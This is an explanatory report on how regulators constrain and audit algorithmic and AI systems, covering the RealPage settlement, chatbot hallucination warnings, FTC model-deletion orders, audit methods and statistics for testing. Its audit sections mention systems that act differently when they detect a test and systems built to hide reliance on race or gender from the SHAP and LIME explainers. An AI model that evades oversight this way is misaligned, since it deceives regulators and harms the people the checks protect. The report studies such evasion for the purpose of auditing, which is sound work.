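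Landlords must also be free to reject a recommendation. The government alleged that RealPage made recommendations slow and difficult to reject and encouraged landlords to let the software accept them automatically. The judgment allows automatic acceptance only within limits that each landlord has set, including a maximum rise or fall. RealPage may not obstruct landlords who override a recommendation, reward landlords for accepting one, or reward its own staff for persuading them to accept.

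Most of these clauses cover features that users can see, so an inspector with a test account could check many of them in an afternoon. But the inspector would need interviews and emails to find out whether RealPage's pricing advisers still press landlords to accept the recommended rents.

### Retraining within 180 days

A model keeps what it has learned even after a company deletes the records it learned from. The judgment therefore requires RealPage to stop using models that break the new rules and retrain them on permitted data within 180 days. The 180 days began when the court entered an interim order binding RealPage to the terms during the approval process. If the court entered that order soon after the November filing, the deadline fell around late May 2026, close to when the judge approved the settlement. The ban on rewarding acceptance took effect as soon as the court entered the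 order.

### What RealPage may still do

The judgment restricts how RealPage uses private data, but the company may still collect it from customers for any permitted use. The software may use a landlord's current leases to price that landlord's own flats, but not a competitor's. An inspector therefore has to trace where each record goes rather than just look for forbidden files. A ban on collection would be easier to enforce, but landlords would then barely be able to use the software to analyse their own buildings.

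There is no limit on the rents themselves. The American Antitrust Institute gave the example of software that tells every landlord in a city to raise rents by 20%. Each landlord might safely raise its rent by 10%, knowing that competitors have probably received the same advice. Rents would rise above the competitive level even though nobody had used private data.

The right to reject a recommendation would not close this gap, because the landlords in the example already reject half of the increase. A cap on recommended rents could close it, but would turn the court into a rent regulator. The institute instead proposed that the department watch rents in the affected cities and seek changes to the judgment if rents stayed too high. For five years, the judgment allows the department to ask the court for further measures if the existing ones have not fully put right the alleged violations.

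### Limits on landlords and on printed reports

The Justice Department has negotiated limits with deployers as well as with RealPage, the provider. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, covers both the company's own pricing software and any it rents. Willow Bridge may not use outsiders' nonpublic data in its own program, even for training, which rules out the year-old leases that RealPage may use. The definition of pricing software excludes general spreadsheet programs such as Microsoft Excel.

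A later paragraph softens the difference by letting Willow Bridge use any pricing product that complies with the RealPage judgment, despite the stricter rules. The terms RealPage negotiated for itself have thus become an acceptable standard for other products. Another landlord, Pinnacle, settled on similar terms in September. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on that settlement, a landlord that chooses another supplier's product needs the supplier to certify that the product meets the required limits. Without that certificate, Pinnacle must accept an outside monitor. Both landlords also promise not to agree with competitors to use a particular pricing product.

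The government's 2023 case against Agri Stats concerned an older way of sharing data. Agri Stats collected figures on prices, costs and output from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them detailed reports about their industry. The government alleged that processors used the reports to keep prices up. Because people read these reports and then set prices themselves, a limit can apply to how old the reports' figures are, how many companies' data they combine and who can buy them.

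American regulators had long experience with rules of that kind. Until 2023, health-sector guidelines treated an exchange of price data as normally safe if an outside party ran it, the figures were more than three months old, and each statistic combined at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. An official could check much of this by reading the report. The RealPage judgment sets an age limit four times as long, and applies it to records that nobody outside the company normally sees.

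### Warnings about false answers

The AGCM's settlements with DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI over hallucinations rely mainly on disclosure. The authority complained that DeepSeek had not warned users about hallucinations clearly and immediately enough. The companies committed mainly to permanent warnings and clearer information before people sign up. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, but maintained that nobody can eliminate them with current technology.

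The timing of the information matters in consumer law. Someone who learns only after paying for a subscription that a chatbot invents facts could not take this into account when choosing the service. A permanent warning reminds people of the risk later, when they are about to rely on an answer, possibly months after signing up.

These limits are easy to check. An official in Rome can open each app, sign up and take screenshots, whereas checking the clauses on RealPage's data requires access to its code and training records. But the warnings don't change the answers. If a chatbot gives a million answers a day and 3% are false, the company can fully keep its promise while giving users 30,000 false answers a day, each with a warning beside it. Some users will check important answers more carefully because of the warning, but others will stop noticing it because they see it every day.

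### Is a duty to try a limit?

DeepSeek's promise to invest commits it to making an effort. Italian and French lawyers distinguish an obligation of means, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient with care, from an obligation of result, such as a courier's duty to deliver a parcel. A doctor who treats a patient with care has met the obligation even if the patient remains ill.

If a limit is a rule that a regulator can check behaviour against, a duty to try counts only if the regulator can describe conduct that would break it. DeepSeek would clearly break its promise if it spent nothing on reducing hallucinations. But if it spent a modest sum and its chatbot became less accurate, it could still argue that it had kept the promise. The promise is therefore a weak limit on the company's procedures and not a limit on what the chatbot tells people.

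The AGCM has good reason to accept such promises. A company that promised its chatbot would never give a false answer would be in breach on the first day, so a sensible company would refuse. The AGCM would then have to choose between a contested case and a ban on the service. Duties of effort are also common in law. Courts regularly decide whether a driver or a builder took reasonable care by comparing what the person did with what competent people normally do. The AGCM could similarly compare DeepSeek's methods with those of other chatbot companies.

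The comparison would be easier if the promise included a number. Suppose a company agreed to cut its chatbot's error rate from 8% to 6% within a year, with an outside laboratory testing it on 1,000 new questions each time. The laboratory would expect to find 80 errors at the start and 60 at the end. Even if the chatbot had not improved at all, luck would produce a drop of two percentage points about one time in twenty. With 5,000 questions, luck would almost never produce a drop that large. The questions would need to stay secret, because the company could otherwise train its chatbot to answer them without fixing its other errors.

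The RealPage judgment combines both kinds of duty. The company must keep recent leases out of training, and its general counsel must certify each year that it has complied. Its antitrust compliance officer certifies only that RealPage has taken "reasonable steps" to comply with that clause, which makes sense because the officer cannot inspect every record. If forbidden data got into a model despite those steps, the officer's statement could still be true, but RealPage would have broken the judgment.

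### Deleting models and banning their use

Some orders require a company to delete an AI model as well as the data used to train it. If a company trains a model on data it had no right to use and then deletes only the data, it keeps most of the benefit. The FTC issued such an order in 2021 against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. The agency alleged that the company had misled many users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures, had kept photographs after users closed their accounts, and had used faces from users' photographs to develop its technology. Everalbum had to delete the photographs from closed accounts, the facial data it had taken without clear consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos.

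The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid added a ban on use. The pharmacy chain had installed facial recognition in hundreds of shops to identify suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False alerts were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. It also had to tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them.

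A ban of this kind is precise and fairly easy to check, since an inspector can look for the cameras and the software contract. But it also rules out accurate systems along with bad ones. Deletion can be harder to verify. A company can show that it has removed a model from its main servers, but it is much more difficult to prove that no copy remains on an engineer's computer or with a customer.

The harm done by deleting a model depends on how much else the model does. The Everalbum order covered models built to recognise faces. Suppose instead that a company spent $100 million training a general chatbot, and one training document in a thousand came from an unlawful source. Deleting the chatbot would destroy a great deal of lawful work and deprive every customer of the product, including those the violation never affected. Retraining without the documents would be more proportionate, though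 it might also cost nearly $100 million. The RealPage judgment takes this approach. The company must stop using the offending models and retrain them, but the retraining clause does not require it to destroy the old ones.

The FTC has since ordered deletion outside facial recognition. In 2024 it required the antivirus company Avast to delete browsing records it had passed to a subsidiary, along with any products or algorithms the subsidiary had derived from them.

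Bans on use have proved less secure than deletion orders, which an agency cannot reverse once the company has destroyed the model. Also in 2024, the FTC barred Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generated customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to produce fake ones. In December 2025, after a change of leadership, the agency set that order aside, concluding that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

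## How regulators observe a system in use

Before a firm is under an order, it seldom has to report what its AI system does. A regulator therefore relies on what customers and insiders tell it, what it can observe from outside, and what information it can legally demand.

The refund agent that counts the 14-day cancellation period from the order date instead of the delivery date looks different from each of these positions. Suppose it still wrongly refuses 20 of the 200 valid requests it receives each day, and nobody at the shop has noticed.

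### Complaints

A customer who thinks the agent is wrong will probably complain to the shop first, and then perhaps to a bank, a review site, a consumer association or a regulator. If one in twenty of the wrongly refused customers complains to someone outside the shop, that makes one complaint a day, or 14 in a fortnight, spread across several organisations.

A good complaint gives the dates of the order, the delivery and the refund request, with a screenshot of the agent's reply. Three or four such complaints would be enough to suggest that the shop is refusing refunds to customers who are still within the legal period, but they would not show whether the shop had told the agent to do so.

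A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works well, because customers cannot complain about errors they do not recognise. A customer who believes the agent's incorrect statement that the return deadline has passed will keep the headphones. Tenants are even less likely to notice that a pricing program has raised their rent by 3%, because they cannot see what the rent would otherwise have been.

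### Whistleblowers and firms that confess

Insiders may know things that customers can't see. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors to fix prices, share out customers or rig bids. The maximum was £100,000 until 2023, when the CMA's *Blowing the whistle on cartels* announced the increase. The CMA says one earlier tip-off led to a £2.8 million fine for two makers of furniture parts.

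The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does not guarantee a reward to people who inform on cartels. Under its *Rewards for information about cartels* (2014), the CMA decides whether to pay anything, does not negotiate, and pays only at the end of an investigation. The amount depends on how useful the information was, how much harm it helped to stop or expose, and the informant's effort and risk. A business that only suspects its competitors of collusion is very unlikely to qualify.

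The scheme does not cover consumer law. If an engineer at the shop notices that the agent is refusing valid requests, she can tell the CMA, but she will get no reward. She could qualify for one if she discovered that the shop and its rivals were using a shared pricing program to exchange confidential prices.

Firms that have taken part in a cartel can apply for leniency, which means immunity or a smaller penalty in return for evidence and cooperation. The policy exposes secret agreements and, as the CMA's *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025) points out, makes cartel members distrust each other, since each knows that another may confess first.

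The CMA strengthened that incentive in October 2025. According to its *Cartels* (2025), only the first firm to come forward before an investigation begins is now guaranteed immunity from fines, prosecution, director disqualification and exclusion from public contracts. A firm that is first to apply after the investigation has begun is unlikely to get more than 75% off its fine, so it would probably still pay at least £2.5 million of a £10 million fine.

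The new guidance also gives algorithmic collusion as an example of conduct that leniency can cover, and the CMA has since confirmed that this includes exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Applicants now confess when they sign the leniency agreement, usually just before the CMA issues its formal objections, rather than at the start. The later confession should help a firm that has doubts about its pricing program but does not yet know whether it has broken the law.

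The CMA received nearly 250 leniency applications in the 12 years before these changes, and has opened roughly as many cartel cases on its own initiative as from leniency. But leniency works only if someone knows they have something to confess. If two pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement between people, the firms using them might not realise it.

### Test purchases and scripted queries

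Regulators, consumer associations and journalists can pose as ordinary customers. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 expressly allows enforcers to make test purchases. Testers follow a script so that others can repeat the test, and they change one detail at a time.

A careless test script would miss the refund agent's fault, which is that it counts days from the order instead of from delivery. Suppose a tester orders headphones with next-day delivery and asks for a refund ten days after they arrive. The agent approves the refund because the order is 11 days old. A second tester chooses slow delivery, receives the same headphones after six days and asks for a refund ten days later. The agent refuses because this order is 16 days old.

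Both testers had the same legal right and waited equally long after delivery. The difference in their results must come from the delivery time, some hidden difference between the two customers, or chance, since an AI system may answer the same question differently each time. If several more pairs of testers got the same result, delivery time would be the likely explanation. Even many complaints would not separate the possible causes as clearly, but each test takes more than a fortnight.

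It is quicker to ask the agent a question, such as whether a customer can return headphones that arrived ten days ago, but the agent may explain the rule correctly and then apply it wrongly to a real order. Tests also cover only the situations that testers thought to try, and a system may behave differently if it detects a test.

### Collecting web pages and prices

A scraper is a program that downloads web pages automatically. A regulator can use one to compare the first price a site shows with the total at checkout, or to record how hundreds of shops change their prices over several months. A scraper would not help with the refund agent, because the shop's returns page correctly lists 14 days from delivery and the refusals happen in private conversations.

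Regulators also review many firms at once, which lawyers call a sweep. In 2025 the CMA examined how more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors displayed their prices. In a later sweep of sites that publish customer reviews, it sent advisory letters to 54 firms, as Cochrane reported after the first year of the new consumer regime. Of the firms it contacted, 90% improved their policies, and the CMA opened investigations into five companies. Such a sweep mostly finds faults on public pages or in published policies, and a changed policy does not prove that the firm follows it.

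The CMA now uses AI agents to look for possible breaches of consumer law across the economy. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) says the agents help the CMA understand what consumers experience and decide where to act. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) also says that "new agentic tools" have helped identify consumer harms at scale.

It is harder to tell what these agents have found. When the CMA described the agents in March 2026, it also mentioned its first eight investigations under the new powers and 100 advisory letters. It did not say that the agents had led to any of these, and the review of 400 businesses is at least as likely a source.

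### Screening for rigged bids and collusion

Screening has produced clearer results in public procurement. In bid rigging, suppliers agree in advance who will win a contract, and the others submit bids designed to lose. The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) describes a demolition firm that sent its prices to a rival and told the rival to "go some 8% to 10% above this". An official who sees only that tender may find nothing odd about the losing bid, but a program can find the pattern if the same firms lose to each other by similar margins in thirty tenders.

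The CMA has built a Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT) and tried it with several public bodies, including the government departments responsible for justice, education and pensions. The trials have begun to produce leads for enforcement. Progress is slow because Britain does not collect losing bids centrally, and some public bodies do not store them in an easily analysed form. Without the losing bids, the data would not show the demolition firms' 8% to 10% gap.

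Some other countries have better data, and their authorities have used similar tools for longer.

| Authority | Tool and data | Results reported by the CMA |
|---|---|---|
| Spain (CNMC) | BRAVA, which uses national and local procurement data, including losing bids | At least 90% of classifications correct; has helped uncover rigged tenders |
| Portugal (AdC) | Access to the national procurement database since 2018; a new tool, Screen-IT, is nearly ready | Rigged bids found for security services and high-voltage cables |
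| South Korea (KFTC) | BRIAS, running since 2006 and now linked to 1,042 public buyers | Helped identify 10 cases in eight years |
| Brazil (CADE) | Cérebro, which also looks for shared wording and similar file metadata | A 2018 investigation of 14 companies over more than 500 tenders; a 2025 case against 16 companies over tenders worth about $2.2 billion |

Rigged contracts are probably a small minority, so even a tool that matched Spain's figure of 90% would raise mostly false alarms. The CMA assumes that bid rigging affects 2% of British procurement when it estimates the cost to taxpayers. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 contracts, 200 of them rigged, and classifies 90% of both the rigged and the honest ones correctly. It would flag 180 rigged contracts and 980 honest ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms.

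In a European study cited by the CMA, Fazekas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on known cartels in seven countries and applied it to about 3.3 million contracts. Around a third, or roughly a million, had patterns associated with possible collusion. No authority could investigate that many contracts, and many of the patterns may have innocent explanations.

The CMA also screens for algorithmic collusion, where innocent explanations for a flag are even more common because honest rivals with similar costs often charge similar prices. It cautions that screening is only part of the evidence and does not replace legal and economic analysis. Investigators use a flag to decide where to look next. Spain is trying to automate some of that follow-up with ATENEA, an agentic system that will interpret the contracts BRAVA flags.

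### Demanding records

A regulator that suspects a particular firm can ask it for the system's records. The CMA sent 46 information notices in the first year of its new consumer powers, according to Cochrane. The CMA's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) explains that the agency can act directly against a firm that ignores a notice or gives false or misleading information. The FTC can demand documents during an investigation, and it can order companies to report on their practices without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used such orders to ask seven companies how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children.

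A regulator would learn far more from the refund agent's decision log than from the complaints or the test purchases. The log shows that the agent refused 280 of 2,800 valid requests over a fortnight. An analyst sorts the refusals by date and finds that every refused customer asked within 14 days of delivery but more than 14 days after ordering. The errors also begin on the night of the update. The regulator now knows how many people the error affected, when it started and whom the shop must repay.

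A log still leaves gaps. If the agent tells a customer it is too late to return an item, and she gives up before making a formal request, the log of decisions may not include her. The delivery dates may be in the courier's records rather than the shop's. Any explanation the agent logs for a refusal may also be wrong, because the model generates it in much the same way as any other text.

Emails and internal test results can show whether the shop knew about the problem. So can the shop's experiments comparing how groups of users respond to different designs. The CMA lists such experiments among the evidence it uses to judge qualities other than price, along with complaints data and studies of how people sign up and cancel.

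### Inspecting code and training data

Inspecting the system itself is the most intrusive method. Regulators can use their own technical staff or hire outside experts, and in a lawsuit each side usually brings its own experts. The CMA has a team of data scientists, engineers and other specialists who can investigate algorithms alongside its lawyers and economists.

If an ordinary program calculated the refund deadline, an inspector could find the fault in minutes, because one line would add 14 days to the wrong date. An agent built on a language model is harder to inspect. The shop correctly instructs it in writing to count from delivery, and the surrounding code supplies both dates. The error comes from the provider's updated model, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

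The inspector can still run an experiment by sending the 280 refused requests through both the old model and the new one, keeping everything else the same. If the old model approves nearly all of them and the new one refuses them, the update caused the problem, even if nobody can explain how. The provider must have kept the old model for this to work.

Australia's competition regulator relied on technical evidence in its case against Trivago, a hotel comparison site that advertised itself as an easy way to find the cheapest room. In 2020, after hearing from experts about the site's algorithm, the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled users. The algorithm gave considerable weight to how much each booking company paid Trivago per click, and often listed a more expensive offer first. A careful user could have found a cheaper offer further down, but could not have seen how payments affected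 the ranking.

Training data can show what a model had the opportunity to learn. This matters for limits like the ban on RealPage training with recent leases, which an inspector could hardly check from recommended rents alone. For the refund agent, training data would probably help much less than the experiment with the two models.

The OECD warns that such opacity can hamper enforcement. It cites a proposal by Hagiu and Wright (2025) to give authorities the right to audit systems after the event, or to make firms disclose documentation on their models, training data and algorithms. Either measure would make it easier to prove breaches of existing law, without forbidding any new conduct.

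### Working out a rule from past outputs

Many people who want to audit a system, including researchers and journalists, can see only its past behaviour. They cannot inspect its inner workings, and sometimes cannot send it new questions. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for auditing systems under these limits in *Rule of Thumb*.

Common methods of explaining a decision need more access. Some use the model's internal numbers, while others, such as SHAP and LIME, change the details of a case many times and track how the answer changes. By default, SHAP needs about 500 extra queries per decision, and LIME needs 5,000. To explain the 280 wrongful refusals, an auditor would need about 140,000 queries with SHAP or 1.4 million with LIME.

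When auditors cannot query a system, they often collect its past outputs, train a stand-in model to imitate it, and study that instead. Rawal and colleagues tested this approach by repeating an audit of Amazon's product rankings by The Markup, a news organisation. They trained five stand-ins on listings scraped from Amazon. All five predicted the rankings with similar accuracy (69% to 72%), but they differed in which product features mattered most. Amazon could therefore dispute an auditor's finding by producing an equally accurate stand-in in which other features mattered most.

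The *Rule of Thumb* method asks how much each fact about a case helps to predict what the system did. It gives every fact a score and adds the scores together:

*C*(*x*) ≈ *F*(*G* + the sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) over the known facts *j*)

Here *C*(*x*) is the system's decision in case *x*, *G* is the starting guess when nothing is known about the case, and *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the score for fact *j*. For yes-or-no decisions, *F* turns the total into a probability. While fitting the scores, the method repeatedly hides a random selection of facts, so the estimate remains useful when only some of the facts are known.

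The starting guess is that the refund agent refuses 10% of valid requests, which corresponds to a *G* of about –2.2. Suppose the method gives a score of 6 to an order being more than 14 days old. Adding that score raises *G* to 3.8 and the estimated chance of refusal to about 98%. If a price below £50 scores only 0.1, it barely changes the estimate. The auditor can conclude, without querying the agent, that it seems to refuse refunds on orders more than 14 days old.

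Applied directly to the Amazon listings, the method found that the most important feature was whether the product belonged to one of Amazon's own brands. It also gave weight to whether Amazon was the seller, a feature the stand-ins had missed. This could be a sign that Amazon favours its own sales over other merchants'.

The method also resists one kind of cheating. Rawal and colleagues tested it on systems that relied on race or gender in real cases but not in the artificial cases that SHAP and LIME generate. In nine of ten experiments, SHAP and LIME identified the hidden factor as the most important one no more than 5% of the time. The new method did so at least 89% of the time in every experiment, and always in six of them. A firm could still mislead an auditor by handing over an incomplete log.

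A fact can help predict an agent's decisions without causing them. If most of the shop's slow deliveries come from one courier, knowing the courier would help to predict refusals, even though the agent ignores the courier and responds to the delay. Similarly, products sold by Amazon might rank higher because they arrive sooner, and scraped listings without delivery times could not rule this out. Adding up separate scores also works poorly if two facts matter only in combination, for example if an agent refuses new customers only when they pay by gift card. Past outputs also contain no information about situations that have not yet arisen.

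Such findings are therefore better used as grounds for demanding records than as a complete case. They may carry more weight under laws that do not strictly require proof of a causal link. Rawal and colleagues count the EU's Digital Markets Act among these laws. They also think the method could be useful under the EU's AI Act, which they read as letting regulators see test data and outputs but not always letting them try new inputs. The Act allows authorities to request the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

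### Changing systems, personal answers and trade secrets

Even a careful observation can become outdated. If a tester records a wrongful refusal in March and the provider updates the model in April, the shop may truthfully reply that its agent no longer behaves that way. The breach still happened, but nobody can repeat the test. The OECD notes that agentic systems may make this problem worse because they adapt continually. Investigators therefore need to record the date and, if possible, the model version, and ask the firm early to preserve old versions and logs.

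Personalised systems raise a different problem because each user may get a different answer. Suppose the agent also became stricter with customers who had returned more than five items in a year. Testers with new accounts would get their refunds every time, so even a hundred tests would not reveal how the agent treats customers with a long history of returns. A regulator could build accounts with realistic histories, which is slow, or recruit volunteers who already have them. The decision log would be better than either because it covers every customer.

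Firms often object that their code and data are trade secrets. This is mainly a reason not to publish them, because a competitor could copy a pricing model and sellers who knew a ranking formula could manipulate their rankings. A regulator can inspect confidential material without releasing it, but may then have to omit from its public decision some details that would help other firms avoid the same mistake. Journalists and researchers have no such access and must usually rely on outputs.

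Regulators keep some of their monitoring methods secret. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wants the government to publish the number of leads and investigations that bid screening produces, and how much it saves, but not the screening methods, because suppliers could use them to avoid detection.

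## How regulators decide that a limit has been broken

The refund agent's decision log shows 280 wrongful refusals in a fortnight. To find against the shop, a regulator needs a limit clear enough to apply, evidence of what the system did, and a standard of proof, meaning how sure the decision-maker must be. The limit here is the customer's right to cancel within 14 days of delivery, and the log is good evidence that the agent breached it. If the limit were only that the agent must treat customers "appropriately", a breach would be much harder to establish from the same log.

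Regulators must be more certain of a breach as a case goes on. The CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement guidance* (2025) requires only reasonable suspicion to open a case, while the FTC needs "reason to believe" that a firm has broken the law before it issues a complaint. To win an ordinary civil case, an American regulator must show that a breach is more likely than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence in the United States and the balance of probabilities in Britain. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so evidence that is enough for a civil order may be too weak for a prosecution.

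### Claims without evidence

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised an accuracy of 98.3% and told customers that the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other everyday writing. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it only on summaries of research papers, half by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it online for anyone to use. The FTC also alleged that the 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text, and that Workado never tested the tool on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted.

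The students had also published results for non-academic writing, where the model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI texts was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts, a rate the FTC compared to a coin toss. The FTC's press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, but according to the complaint that figure covers only the AI-written texts.

The difference matters because the tool's accuracy depends on what people submit to it. Suppose both figures came from one test with 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts. The model would have caught 532 of the AI texts and been right 1,490 times in all, so it must have recognised 958 of the human texts. The same model would be right about 57% of the time on a batch that was nine-tenths AI texts, and about 92% of the time on one that was nine-tenths human texts. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard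 to interpret unless the seller explains what it tested.

The FTC alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate support for it at the time, so the agency did not have to establish the true figure. Lawyers call this support substantiation. A firm must have it before making a factual claim about its product, and cannot wait until a complaint arrives to look for it. This rule saves regulators a great deal of work because they can ask for the firm's evidence instead of designing their own tests.

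Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. Under the order, Workado may not claim that a detection tool works unless the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), that evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. A test on 50 texts would probably fail on quantity, and a test on thousands of research summaries would fail on quality if the tool's customers write advertisements. Results from 2023 might be too old to support a claim about text from this year's models. Workado must also keep its evidence and publish a description of it within a day of making a claim.

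British law has a similar rule. According to the CMA's *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), traders should have evidence for factual claims about their products, and the CMA or a court may find a claim false if the trader cannot produce any.

American lawyers call invented or exaggerated claims about AI "AI-washing". The FTC has kept bringing AI-washing cases despite its change of course on AI. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted thirteen since 2024, several of which rested on companies' lack of evidence for their claims. The thirteenth was simpler because the FTC alleged that the product did not exist. Three marketing companies claimed to sell an AI tool that listened to conversations through smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, they were reselling email lists at a large markup.

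Regulators can demand substantiation only from firms that make claims. A shop that has never advertised its chatbot's accuracy has nothing to substantiate, even if the chatbot regularly gives customers wrong information about refunds.

### Answers that would mislead an ordinary customer

Regulators judge a chatbot's wrong answers under the law on misleading conduct. In Britain, giving false information is unlawful if it is likely to change the average consumer's "transactional decision", such as whether to ask for a refund. The CMA describes this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The description is a legal construct, not a statistical average, and the regulator does not have to find a real customer who changed their mind. Linklaters' *Consumer deep dive* adds that the law prescribes no method for showing a likely effect on decisions.

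A chatbot's answer that wrongly limits refunds to faulty headphones meets the test, because an ordinary customer who believed it would probably keep a working pair. A wrong postcode for the shop's head office is also false information, but it would hardly change what anyone buys or returns.

The test becomes stricter if a firm could reasonably foresee that a group of customers would be especially vulnerable. The CMA's examples include people in mourning. A British airline whose chatbot answered questions about bereavement fares would therefore probably have to consider how the answer would be understood by an average bereaved traveller, who may be less likely to check a linked page.

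Under American law, whether a statement is deceptive also depends on how a reasonable consumer would understand it. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception says that the agency sometimes needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers would take a particular meaning from an advertisement. The agency would seldom need a survey if a chatbot told a customer outright that they had no right to a refund.

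### A chatbot that is wrong only sometimes

A shop might argue that its chatbot answers 99 out of 100 customers correctly, and that one mistake is not a "practice". UPC, a Hungarian cable company, made a similar argument about a clerical error. In 2010 a subscriber named Szabó, who wanted to switch providers without paying twice, asked UPC what period his last invoice covered. UPC replied that it ran until 10 February 2011. The correct date was 10 January, but someone had entered the wrong month. Szabó cancelled from 10 February and then received a bill for 5,243 forints.

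Hungary's consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints for giving a customer, Szabó, the wrong date. A Budapest court overturned the fine because the company had made a single mistake and had not meant to mislead anyone. In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that one wrong answer to one customer was a misleading commercial practice, regardless of UPC's intent, the small sum involved or whether Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere.

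The court gave two reasons for not requiring a minimum number of victims, and both apply equally well to chatbots. EU law sets no such minimum, so if judges invented one, firms and customers would be unsure when the law had been broken. And a customer who has received a wrong answer can hardly prove that other people received it too.

The ruling applies throughout the EU, including Italy. Britain's statute has the same effect because it counts a single act or omission as a commercial practice, even if the firm does not repeat it. In both places, a firm cannot excuse the wrong answer by pointing to the 99 correct ones.

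The American position is less certain. In July the FTC proposed that an incorrect output should not necessarily be a breach. Its older policy treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, but it is unclear which consumers to count. Nearly everyone who receives a false answer about refunds may believe it, but those people may be only one in a thousand of the chatbot's users. The FTC would probably have a stronger case if the shop had promised accurate answers, or had known about the errors and left the chatbot running.

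### Breaking a court order

If RealPage broke the terms of its judgment, it would be in contempt of court. The Justice Department would only have to prove that the company did something the judgment forbids, such as training a model on leases that are too recent.

American courts normally require "clear and convincing" evidence for civil contempt, a higher standard than in an ordinary lawsuit. RealPage gave up that protection in the text negotiated by the Justice Department, which requires showing only that a violation is more likely than not and bars RealPage from arguing for a different standard.

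The lower standard could decide a close case. The judgment requires the lease records in RealPage's training data to be at least 12 months old when the company uses them. The date on a training file might suggest that the records were 11 months old, while RealPage's engineers testify that the date is wrong and the records were 13 months old. A judge who finds the file slightly more believable than the engineers could rule against RealPage under the lower standard, but would probably have to rule in its favour under the usual one.

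It is also harder for RealPage to argue that a clause is too vague to enforce. Courts are usually reluctant to hold anyone in contempt of an ambiguous order, but this judgment allows them to enforce a specific and reasonably detailed clause "whether or not it is clear and unambiguous on its face". That wording would help the department in a dispute over the definition of a "Subject Property".

A violation could be expensive for RealPage even without a fine. The company would have to pay the department's legal, expert and investigation costs, even if the two sides settled before a ruling. The court could also extend the judgment. If evidence of a violation emerges after the judgment expires, the department has four years to bring a case and can ask for the terms to apply for at least four more years.

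### How many tests a regulator needs

Whatever the limit, a regulator that relies on test queries has to make enough of them. If a system makes errors at a true rate *p*, and each test is independent of the others, the chance that *n* tests will reveal at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing an error, the regulator sets this equal to 0.95 and solves for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

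For an error rate of 1%, the answer is 298.1, so the regulator needs 299 tests. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives approximately the same number.

| True error rate | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one error | People wronged per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

An error can be too rare for testers to find easily and still affect many people. An agent that handles a million refund requests a year and makes mistakes on 0.1% of them will harm 1,000 customers. If the average refund is £40, they lose £40,000 in total. A regulator that made 299 test requests would have only about a 26% chance of finding a mistake.

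If 299 tests reveal no errors, the regulator can be fairly confident that the system's error rate is below 1%, because a system with a rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 at most 5% of the time. But the rate could still be 0.5%, which would mean errors affecting 5,000 people in a million.

The formula works only if the tests resemble real requests. Even 3,000 tests would miss the fault in the refund agent if every tester chose next-day delivery and asked for a refund within a week. Asking the same question 299 times mostly tests that one question. A random sample from the shop's decision log avoids both problems, and reading a record costs much less than buying headphones.

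Sampling does not work for rents, which have no agreed right answer, so regulators need different tests to tell whether pricing programs are coordinating.

### Too many errors or bad luck

If the law forbids every misleading answer, one proven case can be enough to establish a breach. A commitment might instead set a maximum error rate, for example that an agent may get no more than 1% of refund requests wrong. If the agent exceeds that rate in a test, the regulator has to decide whether its overall error rate is too high or the test result was due to chance.

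Suppose testers find 9 errors in 500 requests, a rate of 1.8%. The chance that a system with a true error rate *p* makes at least *k* errors in *n* tests is:

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = the sum, from *j* = *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* tests go wrong. An agent that only just complied, with *p* = 0.01, would have a 6.7% chance of making 9 or more errors in 500 tests. Its chance of making 18 or more errors in 1,000 tests would be 1.4%, although the observed error rate is 1.8% in both cases. Luck is a poor explanation for the result from 1,000 tests because unusually good and bad runs tend to even out in a larger sample.

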